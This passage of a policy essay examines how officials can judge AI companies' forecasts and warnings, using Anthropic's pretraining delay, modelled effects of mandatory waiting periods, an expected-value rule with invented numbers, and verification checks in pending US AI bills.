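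Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, argues that alarming forecasts spread so well because optimistic visions of technology had become too familiar to be believed, so promoters and investors turned to stories of disruption. In 2013, two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. In headlines, this became the claim that machines would take 47% of all jobs by 2034. A year later, the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that AI would create enough jobs to offset the losses, and hardly anyone noticed.

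This is good evidence that the media reward alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence that companies profit from making them. The Oxford researchers were academics, and Audétat gives no figures for the statement that large technology companies were the main source of such predictions. The example still shows that a warning can be popular and badly wrong. Audétat cites a later estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that only 9% of American jobs were at risk.

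Separating a warning into its parts helps in weighing it. In the September essay that warned of AI agents taking over the internet, Amodei also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Both statements assume that AI will keep improving very quickly, so anyone who accepts that assumption for the warning should also accept it for the claim about curing diseases.

Warnings of AI-enabled attacks are likely to come true sooner than promises of cures, whoever makes them, because attackers don't have to wait for clinical trials. But job losses, like cures, depend on how quickly institutions change, and warnings about them have often been premature. The kind of effect a forecast describes is therefore a better guide to its accuracy than whether the forecaster fears or welcomes that effect.

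A listener should also ask what the speaker wants in return, because a warning is more credible when the speaker asks for a burden rather than protection. Reactor makers described the cost of an accident because they wanted a limit on what they would have to pay. By contrast, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have obeyed every AI safety law.

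A rule that burdens a large company can still help it if the rule hurts smaller rivals more. Safety rules that cost every developer $50 million a year would take half the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but only a thousandth for one earning $50 billion. The July version of the FRONTIER Act largely avoided this by exempting smaller companies. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists annual audits only for companies with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. Continuous outside assessment applied only to companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

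### What Anthropic's training delay cost

When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubted its sincerity. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November to January is relevant to that doubt because, unlike a proposal, it required a sacrifice.

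*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended. If the new model would have added a tenth to Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion a year, selling it six weeks later would cost the company about $750 million.

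Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. The week before, they had dipped below their original sale price of $83. If investors had expected the delay to be expensive, the shares should have fallen, other things being equal. However, Amodei announced several things that day, and other events could also have moved the price.

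A delay could be costly for Anthropic and still do little for the public. Lifland's model suggests that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. If that is right, Anthropic also gave up very little of its technical lead, and most of what it loses will be later sales.

Anthropic's second commitment may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimated how much such waits would delay AI if companies kept to them as AI research became automated.

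| Milestone | Postponed by a 14-day wait | Postponed by a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI able to do nearly all office work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

*The figures for superintelligence are Gould and Bostock's. The others are Lifland's.*

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that these waits would not provide the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

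Anthropic asks for a legally required wait at least four times as long as the one it has adopted. A company that feared losing ground by acting alone would do this, but so would one that wanted credit for a small sacrifice. Its October draft bill, which Hashim found weaker than the FRONTIER Act, adds to the doubt about its motives. The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, but almost no evidence that they are correct.

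A commitment made in advance would be a stronger signal, provided outsiders could check it and the company could not quietly drop it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in September, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### When a forecast is good enough to act on

Officials can decide how much confidence they need in a forecast by comparing the gain from acting if it is right with the loss if it is wrong. Call the gain *B*, the loss *C* and the probability that the forecast is right *p*. The average result of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is better than doing nothing if

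*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

Suppose developers forecast that AI will soon be able to run laboratories safely, and officials think there is a 30% chance that the forecast is right. The officials are considering two measures, each worth 10 if it is right. A rule requiring developers to report their progress and any accidents would waste 2 if the forecast were wrong, and Congress could easily repeal it. A permanent shield against lawsuits would do 30 in harm if the forecast were wrong, because injured people could not recover their losses. The table adds two versions of the shield with an expiry date. All the numbers are invented.

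| Measure | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Probability needed | Average result at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible reporting rule | 10 | 2 | 17% | +1.6 |
| Permanent liability shield | 10 | 30 | 75% | −18 |
| Shield certain to end after three years | 10 | 4 | 29% | +0.2 |
| Three-year shield with an even chance of becoming permanent | 10 | 17 | 63% | −8.9 |

At a probability of 30%, the reporting rule is worth adopting and the permanent shield is not. If a developer persuaded officials that the probability was 90%, the shield would seem worth adopting too, because it would appear to gain 6 on average. The reporting rule is worth adopting at either probability, so officials can adopt it without deciding which is right. Exaggerated forecasts do the most damage when adopting a measure by mistake would cause a lot of harm.

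A reliable expiry date can make an otherwise unacceptable shield acceptable. But if there is a 50% chance that legislators will make the shield permanent even after the forecast has failed, the expected loss rises from 4 to 17 and the shield is no longer acceptable. The history of reactor liability suggests that this risk is real.

Very large stakes also lower the probability needed to justify a measure. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 10, even the permanent shield would need a probability of only 3%. This is how a promise to end disease, or a warning of human extinction, can seem to justify almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is important here, because nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance of such an event from a 0.3% chance. Another error, which is easier to correct, is to count the value of everything at stake as *B*, when *B* is only the gain from the measure itself. If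 a rule would reduce a possible loss of 1,000 by only 1%, its *B* is 10.

Officials should account for the danger in *B* and not also raise *p* because a possible outcome frightens them, since that would count the danger twice. The court that told the EPA to make neutral biofuel projections similarly distinguished predicting an outcome from wanting to influence it.

The formula compares acting with never acting, but officials can often wait. Suppose that in a year they will know whether the forecast is right, and that waiting reduces the shield's gain from 10 to 8. They would then grant the shield only if the forecast proved right, for an average gain of 2.4, compared with a loss of 18 from granting it now. Waiting has no value if a catastrophe happens first, which is the main argument for acting early. Waiting also achieves little if no new evidence arrives, so a reporting rule is useful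 partly because it makes later decisions easier.

### Checks that could transfer to AI

Governments and companies already use several methods to test promoters' claims in other fields. Some of them appear in the three bills before Congress.

| Check | Where it is in use | What it would need for AI | In the pending bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to internal results | Bank supervision | Skilled staff and a legal right to see records | SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside companies. FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts: independent organisations |
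| Audits | Company accounts | Common standards and independent auditors | FRONTIER Act: yearly audits |
| Registered forecasts | Medical trials | Fixed wording, a deadline and a neutral judge | No direct equivalent |
| Outside forecasters | Biofuel projections | Published track records and early information | No direct equivalent |
| Expiry dates | Reactor liability, cell therapies | A test for renewal, set in advance | FRONTIER Act: on emergency orders |
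| Money at stake | Energy networks, data centres | A measurable result and a company able to pay | Fines in the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, and liability in the SAFE AI Act |

*The details of the FRONTIER Act's audits, orders and fines come from the July version, which Lori Trahan has since revised.*

Giving outsiders access to developers' internal results would help most, because developers know more about their unreleased models. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Jacobs says that under the SAFE AI Act, Americans' safety would never depend on "a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill could achieve this for claims about present models, but inspectors cannot verify a claim about what AI will do in 2030.

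Evaluators also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time. If five companies each released four models a year, and each test took ten specialists six weeks, CAISI would need about 25 full-time specialists. That is affordable, but AI companies compete for the same people. The institute thought government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are so few leading developers.

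Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they assess pay them. To limit this, the July version of the FRONTIER Act required verifiers to be licensed and Congress's auditors to report on their independence every year. Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and had 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill also counted a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". A company could therefore justify a more dangerous model by forecasting a cure for cancer, and the verifier would have to weigh that forecast even though forecasts have been least reliable in medicine.

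Registering forecasts would cost much less. Researchers who run medical trials have to state in advance what they will measure, so that they can't pick the most flattering result later. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 had reported a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 published after registration became standard did so. Other changes may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that researchers previously had a lot of freedom to choose which results to report.

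An AI developer asking for a grant could similarly register what its technology will do, by when, and who will judge the result. The judge would have to use a test that the company cannot withdraw. Developers might respond by forecasting less, so legislators could refuse to consider unregistered forecasts. The SAFE AI Act has a similar provision, which according to Hashim and colleagues would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and keep to them. A company would have to think carefully about its future progress before setting a limit, though a limit is not a prediction.

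Outside forecasters have no product to promote, but superforecasters' predictions about AI have been further off than company leaders'. Officials could use both groups' forecasts to set a range, or follow Todd's rule of thumb and allow up to three times as long as company leaders expect. A government would prepare its defences for the early end of that range and wait until the late end to build expensive power stations. AI has too few finished projects to support a precise percentage like Britain's uplifts.

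Expiry dates can limit either a favour to a company or a restriction on it. The July FRONTIER Act used them for restrictions. A provisional emergency order would end after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government could renew a final order only if it made a fresh finding of danger. Congress could apply the same rule to favours. If each renewal of reactor companies' liability limit had required a fresh finding that private insurance was still inadequate, the limit would have been harder to renew out of habit.

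The pending bills include financial penalties. The July FRONTIER Act would fine a company up to $1 million a day for each ordinary violation and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's revenue was about $178 million a day in September, so the maximum fines would be about 0.6% and 6% of that. The fines would punish concealment and disobedience rather than bad forecasts, which is sensible because fining honest mistakes would discourage companies from giving warnings.

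A government could instead let companies choose how much to stake on their own forecasts, as Ofgem's menu did. Suppose it offers a developer either $40 million with no conditions or $100 million on the condition that the developer pays back $150 million if the technology is late. A company that cares only about the average payment will choose the larger sum if it thinks its chance of being on time is above 60%. Its choice would be better evidence of what it believes than its testimony, provided it could afford the repayment. A start-up might not survive until the deadline, so the government would have to ask it for collateral, as AEP Ohio does with data-centre developers.
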